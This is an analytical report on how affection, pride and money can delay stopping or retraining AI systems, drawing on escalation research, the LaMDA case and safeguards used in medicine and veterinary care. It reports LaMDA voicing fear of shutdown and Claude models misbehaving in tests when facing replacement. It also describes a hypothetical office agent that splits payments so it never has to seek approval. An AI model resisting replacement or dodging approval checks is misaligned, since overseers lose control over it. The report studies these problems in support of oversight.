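Someone who is fond of a model loses it when the company retires it, and may feel she has lost it if retraining changes its character. She may therefore resist a correction even if the product would still work and make money. Someone who is proud of having built the model may welcome the same retraining as an improvement to her design, but fight any finding that the design was wrong from the start. Someone with only money or a career at stake will accept any retraining that keeps the customers, and will retire a much-loved model if its replacement earns more.

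| Tie | Hardest to accept | What would ease the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Affection | A change that makes the system seem like a different one | A successor with the same character and memories |
| Pride | A finding that the system was a mistake | Credit for the work and a part in building the successor |
| Money or career | Lost income, shares or position | A guaranteed job at the same pay |

An observer will learn little about the engineer's motives from her arguments, since people with any of these ties will probably talk about users and performance. An observer can learn more when one tie changes and the others stay the same. If her manager guarantees her job and bonus and she then drops her objection, she was probably objecting because of money. An observer can also compare people with different ties. A tester who talks to the model every day but did not build it and owns no shares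 has mostly affection at stake, while an investor who has never used it has only money at stake.

In the threshold model, all three ties add to the reluctance to stop (A), so any of them can delay a decision. An overseer still needs to know which tie is causing the delay, because guaranteeing someone's bonus, for example, won't ease their grief.

### Staw's experiment and the attempts to repeat it

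Most research on why people struggle to give up their own projects concerns pride. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive at a struggling company with two divisions. They read ten years of sales and earnings figures for both. Some students then chose which division would get an extra $10 million for research and development, while the others were told that another executive had made the choice. Half the students learned that five years later the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined further, and half learned the reverse. They then split $20 million between the divisions as they liked.

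Among students who had made the first choice themselves, those who got bad news put 64.8% of the new money into the same division, and those who got good news put in 46.0%. The pattern was weaker among students who had not made the first choice. Staw argued that people invest more in a failing choice to prove that it was right. Affection is an unlikely cause, because the division was imaginary and the exercise took only a quarter of an hour.

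Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) changed the decision to one about advertising or product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 business students. On average, the students reinvested 54% after bad news and 55% after good news. Most of the comparisons were small, but five of the seven went in the opposite direction to Staw's. In an earlier attempt that stayed closer to the original, 96 people reinvested only 46% after bad news.

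Michał Białek and two colleagues used a Polish translation of Staw's text in a study published in *Economics and Business Review* (2021). Their 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had, gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The researchers had left out a step in which Staw's students explained their first choice in writing, which may have helped commit them to it. More recent attempts are less negative. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of replications, lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results.

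Even if the effect is real, it may not be a mistake. Armstrong's group points out that Staw's students had too little information to work out which division would earn more, so they could have justified either choice. An overseer who keeps repairing a faulty model may likewise have good reason to think the next repair will work.

*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) offers a different explanation of why people persist with their own choices. People usually prefer the option they chose, whereas those who inherit an option may not. In two experiments, participants who had not made the first choice but preferred it persisted about as much as those who had made it. Once the researchers accounted for preference, responsibility had no further effect. Preferring an investment is very different from loving it, but the finding suggests that a manager who inherits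 a model and likes it could be as slow to stop it as the person who built it.

### Software projects that go on too long

Mark Keil, an information systems researcher at Georgia State University, has looked for escalation in real projects. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai sent surveys to 2,231 auditors, whom they considered the best witnesses because auditors watch projects closely but do not run them. They asked a random 70% to describe a project that had kept receiving resources when it should have been stopped or redirected, and the rest to describe one that had gone smoothly. The results suggest that between 30% and 40% of software projects escalate to some degree.

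Keil and colleagues asked auditors whether the main decision-maker had been emotionally attached to the project. They treated attachment as one of three signs that someone needed to justify a past decision, along with having started the project and having repeatedly spoken up for it, so their measure mixes affection with pride. It also relies on auditors' guesses about someone else's feelings, and the auditors had picked the project because it went wrong.

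How close a project was to completion distinguished the two kinds of project best, correctly classifying more than 70% of each. Software teams are known for reporting that a project is 90% complete for half of its duration. A team that always believes one more retraining will make its model safe would be in a similar position.

One of Keil's cases involved an AI system. In the early 1980s the manufacturing division of a computer company he calls CompuSys began building Config, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) to help sales staff put together orders without errors. McGraw Hill's *CompuSys*, a textbook version of the case, describes the high hopes of the project's two leaders, who planned to base Config on an earlier success of theirs. The sales staff had no incentive to use Config, and it was not properly connected to their price-quoting software.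 Over 17 quarters they used it for no more than about 5% of their quotations. The company ended the project after spending more than a decade and millions of dollars on it.

Keil (2019), in *Identifying and Rescuing Seriously Troubled Projects*, lists emotional attachment among seven reasons why the Config project lasted so long. The others include empire building, loose controls, rivalry between departments and treating the project as research, any of which could have kept it going without emotional attachment. Another of his cases is a database project at California's motor vehicle department, whose head gave no sign of being attached to it. The department's data centre director called the project "a turkey", but the head had already committed $35 million or $40 million to it. He later admitted to having probably wasted another $6 million to $12 million "trying to save that first investment".

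### Small drug companies with one drug

Money and careers can produce the same pattern by themselves. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002, and compared established companies with small ones that had no approved drug and only one or two in development. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials also test whether it works, and Phase III trials repeat the test on far more patients at far greater cost.

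| | Established companies | Small companies | Small companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Moved from Phase II to Phase III | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The small companies continued more often with drugs that turned out worse, and those with the most cash persisted most and had the worst results. An earlier study attributed a similar but weaker pattern to large companies' greater experience in running trials, but inexperience does not easily explain the link with cash. Guedj and Scharfstein think managers of the small companies were reluctant to give up the only drug they had, and that those with plenty of cash did not have to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial.

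Their model is close to the threshold model. Suppose that a successful Phase II trial would be worth $200 million, the trial costs $20 million and the company could sell the drug now for $10 million. The company should run the trial if the chance of success is at least 15%. If running the trial is also worth $10 million to the managers personally, they will run it at 10%. This private benefit could be a job, or skills useful only on that project, or it could stand for overoptimism about the drug. Guedj and Scharfstein did not measure anyone's feelings, and they can explain the pattern without assuming that managers feel affection for the drug.

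A start-up whose only product is a companion app is in a similar position to the small drug companies. Stopping the app may mean closing the business, whereas a company with several models can retire one and move its staff to another. If the comparison holds, such start-ups will be slower to stop a failing system even when nobody on the staff is fond of it.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine worked in the part of Google responsible for the ethical use of AI. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, to see whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. He also talked with it about religion, rights and personhood, and came to believe that it was a person.

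In April 2022 Lemoine gave Google executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?", which contained an interview that he and a collaborator had edited together from several conversations. In it, LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off and added, "It would be exactly like death for me." Some of the questions were leading. For example, Lemoine told the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asked whether this was true. The model enthusiastically agreed.

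Google reviewed Lemoine's claims and concluded that the evidence was against them. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and took his complaints about Google to the staff of a congressional committee. In June the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to about 200 colleagues, calling LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asking them to take good care of it while he was away. He then went public through The Washington Post and published the interview himself. Google dismissed him in July.

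The Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, also tried the model. When she asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it did not. Lemoine said it had behaved like a robot because she had treated it like one. He may well have been right, but a model that adapts its answers to whoever is talking to it would also have told him that it was a person.

Affection and sincere belief both explain Lemoine's conduct better than money or pride in authorship, since his job was to test LaMDA and his campaign led to his dismissal. He told the Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. Anyone who believes a system is a person has a reason to protect it, whether or not they like it, and the record does not show whether his belief or his fondness came first.

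Lemoine wanted researchers to get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. Google had not proposed to shut the model down, so this was not an example of the empathic shutdown problem, but his request would still have affected oversight by letting LaMDA refuse tests that might reveal a fault. He had no authority to grant it, and the executives who did were not persuaded. They had a commercial interest in the decision, because recognising LaMDA as a person would have threatened a valuable product. Google later used a version of the model in Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT.

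### Bomb-disposal operators and their robots

People who work with a machine can be fond of it and still put it at risk. For her 2013 doctorate at the University of Washington, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists about the robots they steered by remote control to inspect and disarm explosives. The robots cannot talk and look nothing like people.

The specialists insisted that the robots were tools, but some named them, often after celebrities or their own wives and girlfriends, and some painted the name on the machine. When an explosion destroyed a robot, their first reaction was usually anger at losing important equipment, but some also felt sad and would call it a "poor little guy" or mention holding a funeral for it. Some also saw the robot as an extension of themselves, which is different from being fond of it as a companion.

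The soldiers told Carpenter that the chance of losing the robot did not affect their decision to send it into danger. This is the closest thing to direct evidence about how a working bond affects such decisions, and it goes against attachment bias. However, soldiers have a strong professional reason to deny that sentiment influences them, and Carpenter did not check their answers against records of what they had done.

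Their answer is still plausible. If the robot did not go, a person might have to walk up to the bomb, and a little sadness about a machine matters very little compared with that risk. The danger from an AI system is often less obvious and falls on people the team will never meet, so the same fondness could affect the team's decisions more.

### What is known about AI developers

AI company staff have rarely described their feelings about particular models in public. In a question-and-answer video Anthropic released in December 2025, Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of its Claude models, called Claude 3 Opus special and said that some later models seemed less psychologically secure. Her remarks express fondness, but they are also a professional judgment that could be correct, and they do not show how she would decide whether to retire a model. Staff can also dislike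 a model that users love, like the OpenAI researcher who hoped that GPT-4o would die soon.

No published study appears to have measured developers' attachment to a model and compared it with their decisions about whether to retrain, restrict or retire that model. The idea that affection delays such decisions inside AI companies therefore remains a hypothesis, and commercial motives explain many of the same facts. OpenAI could have released its flattering GPT-4o update because users liked it, and restored GPT-4o in August 2025 for the subscription income, even if nobody at the company was attached to the model. Knox and colleagues name commercial incentives, short design cycles and a wish to make the characters believable as likely causes of harmful companions.

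Staff who are attached to a model might influence a decision about it even when somebody else makes that decision. Escalation, as Keil and colleagues define it, does not require the person in charge to know that a project is failing. Employees may keep bad news from their superiors (the "mum effect"), or superiors may hear it and disregard it (the "deaf effect"). A tester who is fond of a model could describe a worrying result as a quirk, and a manager with no feelings about the model would then keep it running because of that report. Fear for one's career has the same effect. In a laboratory experiment that Keil and colleagues cite, people were more likely to continue a doubtful project if they believed that only they knew its prospects and that stopping it would damage their reputation.

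Evidence of affection itself would have to come from cases where it conflicts with financial interest, such as teams that keep an unprofitable model running for themselves after customers have left, or that resist retraining that would raise sales. Researchers would also have to rule out pride, perhaps by comparing the people who built the model with colleagues who joined later and only used it.

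### Teams with a long-lived agent

An office may become more closely tied to an AI agent than the company that made the agent is. Suppose six people work with the same agent for eight months, and each spends ten minutes a day correcting it. They teach it which clients want a phone call, how the director likes her figures set out and when to ask before sending anything. Over 160 working days, this adds up to 160 hours. If a spreadsheet program fails, they can install another copy, but a new copy of the agent would lack everything they had taught the old one.

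The team should nevertheless weigh a reset by the work needed to get back to the same point, not by the 160 hours, which it has already spent whatever it decides. If the agent's saved notes preserve three-quarters of what it learned, the team will need about 40 hours to teach it the rest. Someone who says "we've put eight months into this" is counting the past investment, much as the head of California's motor vehicle department did.

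A reset can also cause a loss that is easier to overlook, because staff have learned things about the agent, such as which of its summaries they can trust and which they have to check. Retraining can make that knowledge wrong even if the agent keeps all its memories. It would still know everyone's name and preferences, so people might go on trusting it with tasks that it now does badly. Staff need time to test the retrained agent and learn its new weaknesses, and an overseer should count that time in the legitimate loss L.

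The three ties may be hard to separate in such a team. The agent's habits are partly the team's own work, so a finding that they are unsafe is also a criticism of the people who taught them. The person who manages the agent best may have gained standing in the office by doing so and, like a drug company manager whose skills fit only one project, would lose some of it if the agent were replaced. Some of the staff may simply like the agent. Nobody seems to have studied how attached teams become to such agents, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of short conversations produced measurable attachment.

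A habit that the team values can also be the fault that needs correcting. Suppose an agent used to ask for approval before every payment, and the staff, tired of the interruptions, taught it to stop asking about small ones. It now splits large payments into small ones and asks about none of them. A reset would remove both the problem and the convenience, and the staff may object because they see the agent as finally working the way they want. An outside auditor would know much less about the agent than the staff do, but would be more likely to ask why it had stopped seeking approval.

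## Safeguards tested in medicine, veterinary care and business

Hospitals, vets, research laboratories and companies have looked for ways to stop people from delaying decisions because they are too personally involved. Some bring in an outsider, and others set the conditions for stopping in advance. The table lists the main safeguards, starting with those backed by the strongest evidence.

| Safeguard | Who decides, and when | Best evidence |
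|---|---|---|
| Ethics consultation | Family and doctors, after an adviser joins a dispute | A randomised trial in seven hospitals |
| Time-limited trial of treatment | Family and doctors, on an agreed date | A before-and-after comparison in three hospitals |
| Business stopping rule or new decision-maker | A rule set before launch, or a manager who did not launch the product | Laboratory experiments with invented products |
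| Endpoint for an animal experiment | Research staff or a vet, when an agreed sign appears | Studies of which signs predict death |
| Quality-of-life scale or diary | Usually the pet's owner, at any time | Tests of the questionnaires, not of the decisions |
| Second assessor | The owner, after hearing the vet's view | Interviews and clinic records |

Researchers have measured changes in what people did when they used ethics consultation, time-limited trials or business stopping rules. People use the other safeguards mainly because of law or professional advice. None of these studies compared a safeguard's effect on people with strong bonds to its effect on people with weak ones, so any effect on attachment bias is an inference.

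### Ethics consultation

An ethics consultation brings an adviser or a small committee into a dispute about a patient's care. The adviser helps the family and doctors decide but cannot end treatment. In a 2003 trial, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues randomly assigned 551 adults in intensive care at seven American hospitals to a consultation or to usual care. In each case, staff or relatives disagreed, or were about to, over questions such as whether to continue life support or turn to comfort care. The consultants explained the dispute in plain terms, drew on hospital policy and case law, and asked what the patient would have valued.

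According to Nanavaty's summary in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, patients who died before leaving hospital had spent an average of 8.7 days there if they had an ethics consultation, compared with 11.6 days if they did not. They had spent 6.5 days on a ventilator, compared with 8.2. The consultations did not affect how many patients died. Relatives and staff were satisfied and did not feel coerced by the consultant, so an outsider can apparently shorten treatment without making the family feel overruled.

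The comparison of days covers only patients who died. Consultations were assigned at random, but deaths were not, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Also, fewer days are an improvement only if the extra days would not have helped the patient. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) defines nonbeneficial treatment as life support for patients who had been in intensive care for five days and did not survive to discharge. Doctors can apply that definition only after a patient has died or been discharged, because they cannot know during treatment who will survive.

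Some veterinary hospitals have copied the idea. *There Was a Sense That Our Load Had Been Lightened* describes a committee of four faculty members, a social worker and three technicians at North Carolina State University's veterinary hospital. The committee was also recruiting one or two people from the local community. It clarifies the question, gathers facts and opinions, recommends what to do and asks for feedback afterwards. Its technicians can speak for the staff who have to carry out futile treatment. But no trial appears to have tested whether such committees shorten futile treatment in animals.

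Other veterinary schemes aim mainly to reduce stress on staff. The People's Dispensary for Sick Animals, a British charity, found that only 49% of its hospitals were completely satisfied with how much they discussed ethically difficult cases. *Reducing Moral Stress in Veterinary Teams* examines the charity's proposal for open group discussions. These might help a technician say that a cat has suffered long enough, but the charity proposed them to reduce conflict and stress, not to change when treatment ends.

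Consultations usually start because somebody objects, so a team is unlikely to request one if everyone on it is fond of an AI system and wants to keep it.

### Time-limited trials of treatment

In a time-limited trial, doctors and family agree to try a treatment for a set period, name the signs that would show it is working, and set a day to meet again. They meet that day whether or not anyone has objected to the treatment. If the signs have not appeared, they normally turn to comfort care.

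In the invented case of Ruth and her cat, the vet could have proposed in March that they continue chemotherapy only if, on 1 May, Tilly was eating unaided and maintaining her weight. Tilly rallied in the spring, so she would have passed. She would probably have failed the same test on 1 August. Ruth would still have grieved, but she would not have had to ask herself at every appointment whether to stop treatment.

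Chang, Neville and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, trained intensive-care doctors at three public hospitals in California to offer time-limited trials routinely. They compared 113 patients from before the training with 96 from after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors held a formal family meeting | 60% | 96% |
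| Median stay in intensive care | 8.7 days | 7.4 days |
| Patients on a ventilator | 86% | 73% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 58% | 58% |

Other things may have changed at the hospitals over the same period. The training also led to many more family meetings, and these conversations may have mattered more than the deadline. The steady death rate suggests that the trials did not cause many additional deaths, though a study of 209 patients could miss a moderate difference.

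Vets sometimes do the same thing informally. Gray and Radford (2022), in *Using electronic health records to explore negotiations around euthanasia decision making*, found a note in which a British vet recorded a plan to give a dog two drugs together and put it to sleep within the week if they did not help significantly. The *2016 AAHA/IAAHPC End-of-Life Care Guidelines*, for American vets, recommend a written treatment plan and periodic reviews. They also suggest a separate follow-up visit after a terminal diagnosis, because an owner who has just heard the news may be too upset to plan. The guidelines do not measure the effect of this advice.

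An agreed date does little to limit a delay if the person who wants more time can ignore it. For *Handling End-of-Life Situations in Small Animal Practice*, Deelen, Meijboom and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 Dutch vets. The vets often gave owners time to think, with pain relief for the animal and an agreed check-up to limit the wait. In exceptional cases the owner came back late or not at all. The vets found this stressful, but Dutch law gives the owner the final say.

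Trials can also end too soon. Suppose 40 of 100 patients would recover with a treatment, but 10 of those 40 show no improvement in the first five days. After a five-day trial, doctors would stop treating those 10, and nobody would learn that they could have recovered. Whoever sets the end date needs to know how long the treatment usually takes to work.

### Stopping rules and new decision-makers in business

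A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which an activity must end. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin ran experiments on whether managers would drop a new product after poor results. Many continued when they should have stopped, an example of escalation of commitment.

Giving the managers better information when they had to decide did not solve the problem. Committing to a rule in advance reduced it, and so did giving the decision to somebody new. Both remedies limit the original manager's freedom to explain away bad news. Better information may also do little for people who oversee AI systems, because someone who already discounts signs of trouble, as many owners of flat-faced dogs do, may discount another safety report.

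Some support comes from outside the laboratory. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers left. Banks in trouble also tend to replace their managers, so the new managers' detachment may not be the whole explanation.

The experiments used invented products that nobody had spent years building or had reason to love. A new decision-maker may also like the product she inherits and be as slow to stop it as the person who chose it, so the role should go to someone with no existing preference for it.

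If the manager who launches a product also writes the rule for cancelling it, she can set the limit so low that sales will never fall to it. A rule that is too strict will cancel a good product that starts slowly. The company needs someone else to check the limit against results from earlier products and approve it before launch.

### Endpoints fixed before an animal experiment

Scientists who experiment on live animals routinely set a humane endpoint before they begin. This is a sign at which staff must kill the animal, treat it or take it out of the experiment. A common one is the loss of 20% of body weight. Typically the researcher proposes the sign, a committee approves it along with the project, and animal-care staff check for it. The European Union's 2010 directive on laboratory animals requires researchers to avoid death as an endpoint as far as possible and to use earlier, humane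 ones.

A researcher may want to delay euthanizing a mouse because another day could bring more data, and a technician who has looked after it for weeks may hesitate out of attachment. With a numerical threshold for euthanasia agreed beforehand, neither has to decide on the day whether the mouse has suffered enough.

Researchers have measured which signs predict death. In some infections, for example, a mouse's body temperature falls well before it dies, so staff can kill it earlier and still record the result. If the limit for doing so is badly chosen, staff kill animals that would have lived, since some infected mice lose more than 20% of their weight and recover. Small pilot studies can help to set a better limit.

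*Veterinarians and Humane Endings* (Knesl, Hart and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a pet's owner and vet could agree in advance to choose euthanasia once the animal's individual quality-of-life scores fall to 30–50% of normal. The paper offers this as advice and does not test it.

### Quality-of-life scales and diaries

The best-known quality-of-life scale for pets comes from the American veterinary cancer specialist Alice Villalobos. Owners score the animal from 0 to 10 under seven headings, whose initials give the scale its name, HHHHHMM. A total above 35 means the animal's life is good enough to continue hospice care. The scores below are invented examples for Tilly in August.

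| Heading | What the owner judges | Tilly's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt | Pain control and breathing | 6 |
| Hunger | Whether she eats enough | 3 |
| Hydration | Whether she drinks enough | 5 |
| Hygiene | Whether she is clean and free of sores | 6 |
| Happiness | Joy, interest and response to the family | 4 |
| Mobility | Whether she can get about | 5 |
| More good days than bad | The balance of recent days | 4 |
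| Total | | 33 |

Tilly falls just short. But Ruth is spoon-feeding her, and the scale's hunger section includes a question about whether hand-feeding helps. If Ruth scores hunger at 6 because Tilly finishes what is on the spoon, the total rises to 36 and Tilly passes. A passing total can also hide a severe problem. A dog that can hardly breathe might score 0 for hurt and 8 for everything else, for a total of 48, although under the scale's instructions trouble breathing outweighs every other concern. The individual limits that Knesl and colleagues suggest would flag that dog's score for hurt.

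Villalobos (2019), in *Supportive Care for People With Disabilities*, describes how one family used the scale. Lucy, an eleven-year-old golden retriever, was the assistance dog of a woman who used a wheelchair. Lucy's cancer spread eight months after treatment to kill the cells left after surgery. Steroids and oral chemotherapy allowed her to work for six more weeks. Her handler and the handler's mother chose euthanasia when her score fell below 35. They kept to that threshold even though it meant losing both a companion and practical help. This is a single case reported by the scale's inventor, so it cannot show that they would have waited longer without the scale.

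Researchers have tested such questionnaires much more than they have tested the decisions people make with them. Fulmer, Laven and Hill (2022) compared nine general scales in *Quality of Life Measurement in Dogs and Cats*, and only five asked about pain. None of the nine studies had checked whether two people scoring the same animal would agree. That test matters most here because it could show whether a devoted owner scores her dog higher than a less attached relative does. The review found almost no statistical testing of HHHHHMM.

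Testoni, De Vincenzo and colleagues (2023) have since filled part of that gap. For *Validation of the HHHHHMM Scale in the Italian Context*, they collected scores from 295 people whose dogs had died after chronic illness. The seven items were reasonably consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is the maximum). A model in which all the items measure one thing fitted the data only partly until the researchers allowed for overlap between neighbouring items. The average total was 41, and a fifth of owners gave scores that counted as unacceptable.

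The participants also completed the Lexington attachment scale. More attached owners grieved more, but Testoni and colleagues report no link between attachment and the quality-of-life scores. This is mildly encouraging, since more attached owners should have given their dogs higher scores if attachment made them overlook suffering. However, the owners scored their dogs from memory after the death, and no vet scored the same dogs for comparison.

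Few people use these quality-of-life tools. Kiss and colleagues found them rare among pet owners, and neither of the two vets they interviewed used one routinely. *Assessment of the Awareness and Use of Quality of Life Tools* (Rhein, Klee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 251 German vets, of whom 4.4% could name a tool. After the survey explained what counted as a tool, 8% named one they used. Vets said they lacked time, saw little need for the tools, or disliked forcing an individual animal into a scheme, though 74% could imagine regularly using a validated questionnaire.

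A diary is easier for an owner to use than a scale and may be better at revealing slow change. Some of the Dutch vets told Deelen and colleagues that they encouraged owners to write down changes at home and then discussed the notes at the next visit. They thought that seeing an animal every day can make it harder for an owner to judge its condition. An owner whose notes show that her dog climbed the stairs in June and that she carried him in August can see the decline. The vets believed that diaries helped, but nobody measured whether owners who kept them decided earlier.

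### A second assessor

The vet is usually the only other person who assesses the animal. The Dutch vets said they examined it first and then considered the owner's position. If the animal was suffering badly with no prospect of improvement, they pressed for euthanasia. Otherwise they might order tests to confirm a diagnosis, ask a colleague or give the owner time. When an owner seemed not to see a problem, they pointed out the signs and explained their urgency.

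Gray and Radford started with British vets' notes on 2,000 dog and cat consultations from 2018 that mentioned euthanasia or related subjects. They analysed just under 150 in which the owner and vet postponed euthanasia with a definite plan. Either the vet or the owner raised the subject, and vets steered the conversation by describing the animal's poor condition, giving a personal opinion, or listing euthanasia among several options. In one note, the vet allowed the owner a weekend to accept the decision but wrote that after another week or so it would become a welfare case.

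Vets could not always persuade owners. One owner responded with a video of the cat jumping and walking around. Others wanted a last day with the animal or were waiting for relatives to arrive. Because the researchers chose records of delay, the study cannot show how often steering owners works or whether it leads them to decide sooner.

Cooney and Kipperman (2023) argue in *Ethical and Practical Considerations Associated with Companion Animal Euthanasia* that vets have a duty to raise euthanasia, because waiting for the owner to do so is likely to prolong suffering. They recommend discussing it before a crisis and giving the owner definite signs to watch for, such as refusing all food or vomiting every day. This advice comes from practitioners' experience, but following it would at least have kept Ruth and her vet from each waiting for the other to speak.

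A second assessor brings biases too. *Clinical Veterinarian Perspectives on Euthanasia for Pets*, a survey of vets in Türkiye, found that views of the same kinds of case varied with vets' pet ownership, years in practice and experience of euthanasia. Outsiders can also err towards acting too soon as well as too late. In a survey that Cooney and Kipperman cite, 42% of vets said they had at least once used euthanasia to resolve a difficult case when it may not have been best for the animal.

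Some owners want the vet to tell them what to do, while others want only the facts and are likely to resent an assessor who presses them. Kiss and colleagues found that owners who felt emotionally supported by their vet rated the burden of the decision at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for those who did not. Part of the difference may be due to how distressed the owners already were, but a second assessor can still be kind while disagreeing with an owner.

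### A proposed stopping rule for a companion AI

The following proposed rule combines several of these safeguards. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are only illustrations. It is written for a companion app whose most serious known danger is that it might encourage a suicidal user.

| Part of the rule | Proposed setting |
|---|---|
| Measure | The number of 400 simulated crisis conversations in which the companion encourages self-harm or discourages the user from seeking help |
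| Threshold | Five or more, confirmed by a second set of 400 within two days |
| Review date | The first working day of every month, and the day after any serious incident |
| Decider | A named official who has never used the companion and whose pay does not depend on it |
| Action | Suspend the companion, keeping its weights and users' saved memories |
| Restart | Only after a repair passes a fresh test; retire the model after two failed repairs |

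The second test makes the company less likely to suspend an acceptable companion because of a chance result. Suppose the company would tolerate a true rate of 0.5%, or an average of two harmful conversations in 400. A companion with that rate would still produce five or more in about 5% of tests. If tested every month, it would have nearly an even chance of failing at least once in a year. If the company suspends it only after two failures in a row, the chance of wrongly suspending it in a year drops to about 3%.

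Waiting for a second test also leaves some dangerous systems running. A companion with a true rate of 2% would fail a single test about 90% of the time but both tests only about 81% of the time, so roughly one in five such companions would stay in use until the next review. To limit the harm, the company could pass crisis conversations to trained staff as soon as a companion fails the first test.

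The company should set the threshold before launch, when no user has a companion to lose, and have someone outside the product team approve it. After a failure, the decider may stop the system sooner than the rule requires but may not raise the threshold. The limit of two repairs comes from the earlier office agent example, where a third repair was unlikely to work. The decider also controls the restart, because a team that misses the companion has a reason to bring it back too early.

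A decider who has never used the companion can still be swayed by its pleas, as the robot experiments showed, so she should read test results instead of chatting with it. She may also underestimate what users will lose, so she should read statements from them and from the product team before launch, when their evidence can still affect the threshold.

The company should tell users about the rule when they sign up. On the day of a suspension, it should tell them what the test found and offer them a person to talk to. Some will still feel overruled. They could ask for an independent check of whether the testers classified the conversations correctly, but the companion would stay off during the check.

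## What AI companies and lawmakers have tried

A rule like the one proposed for the companion app would be new to the largest AI developers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people can interrupt AI systems, finds that none of these developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. Companies and governments have instead tried to make ending a model or service less harmful, to keep people from becoming so attached, or to give somebody the legal power to stop a service.

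### Keeping the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of those its own staff use heavily, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that some users value a particular model, that researchers still have much to learn from old ones, and that models might have interests of their own. Safety was another reason, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

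Storing a model can make a shutdown temporary, and so lower the risk at which an overseer should act. In the earlier worked example, stopping the system causes a loss of 10 and the harm would be 100, so the threshold is 10%. Suppose the loss is 10 if the model never comes back, but only 2 if investigators clear it and restore it within a month. If they manage this half the time, the average loss is 6, and the overseer should act at a risk of 6%.

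This works only if the company can restore what users valued. An October 2026 column on 凤凰网 notes that a companion's manner also depends on its character settings, its safety rules and the software that chooses which memories to bring into a conversation. Anthropic's promise covers the model's weights but none of these. Chat logs contain only the character's past replies, so they can't be used to reproduce how it would have answered next.

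The promise also makes no exception for a model the company withdraws because it is dangerous. Researchers could use the stored weights to find out what went wrong, but people who miss the model could press for its return. The company would need a separate rule on who may restart a stored model and what tests it must pass first.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a procedure and published a support page for people changing models.

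### Claude Opus 3 after its retirement

On 5 January 2026 Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company could not keep every old model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because it was "beloved by many users" inside and outside the company.

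Anthropic therefore openly counted affection for a model, including its staff's, as a reason to keep it. This is not evidence of attachment bias, because Anthropic was retiring old models to reduce cost and complexity, not because it thought Opus 3 was dangerous, and the users' loss was a legitimate part of L. A much-loved model with a serious fault would be a harder test of whether attachment biases the decision.

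In its interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing "musings, insights, or creative works". The interviewers suggested a blog, the model agreed enthusiastically, and Anthropic planned to post its essays weekly for at least three months. The interviewers had also told the model how users had responded to it. That information and the suggestion of a blog could each have shaped its answers, and Anthropic acknowledges that context can bias them. Because a blog costs little, weak evidence of what a model wants may be enough to justify one, but it would not be enough to justify keeping a dangerous model in service at its own request.

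Measures like these could strengthen the bond between users and a model that retiring it would break. Freire and colleagues argue that once people describe a language model as a speaker or companion, users easily bring human social expectations to it. Publishing a retired model's essays encourages people to describe it in those terms.

Keeping one model available may also encourage people to ask for others. In an online discussion of the original promise, *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one reader suggested restarting old models from time to time to satisfy their wish for self-preservation. Another replied that this would have most of the costs of running them full-time and few of the benefits. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available but has not promised to do the same for other models. On *Model deprecations*, a page for developers, it says it hopes to make past models public again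 "at some point", which users still attached to a retired model could take as a reason to wait for it.

Anthropic's two statements contain no figures on whether these measures have reduced users' grief or made its models less likely to resist replacement. The company could measure the effect on grief by comparing users of Opus 3 with users of a model it only stored. Before announcing either retirement, it would need to ask both groups how attached they were, because it chose Opus 3 partly for its devoted following.

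### Making a companion easier to leave

Knox and colleagues treat each likely cause of a harmful trait as a point where designers, companies or lawmakers could intervene. One cause is design that leads users to believe a companion has feelings and desires. If this makes people protective, developers could start by preventing companions from saying they fear deletion or suffer when the user is away.

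Another cause is giving users what they want in the moment instead of what they want overall. Knox and colleagues compare this to handing a cigarette to someone who wants to smoke now but is trying to quit. A companion that responds to "I should go to bed" by starting a new story would be doing much the same.

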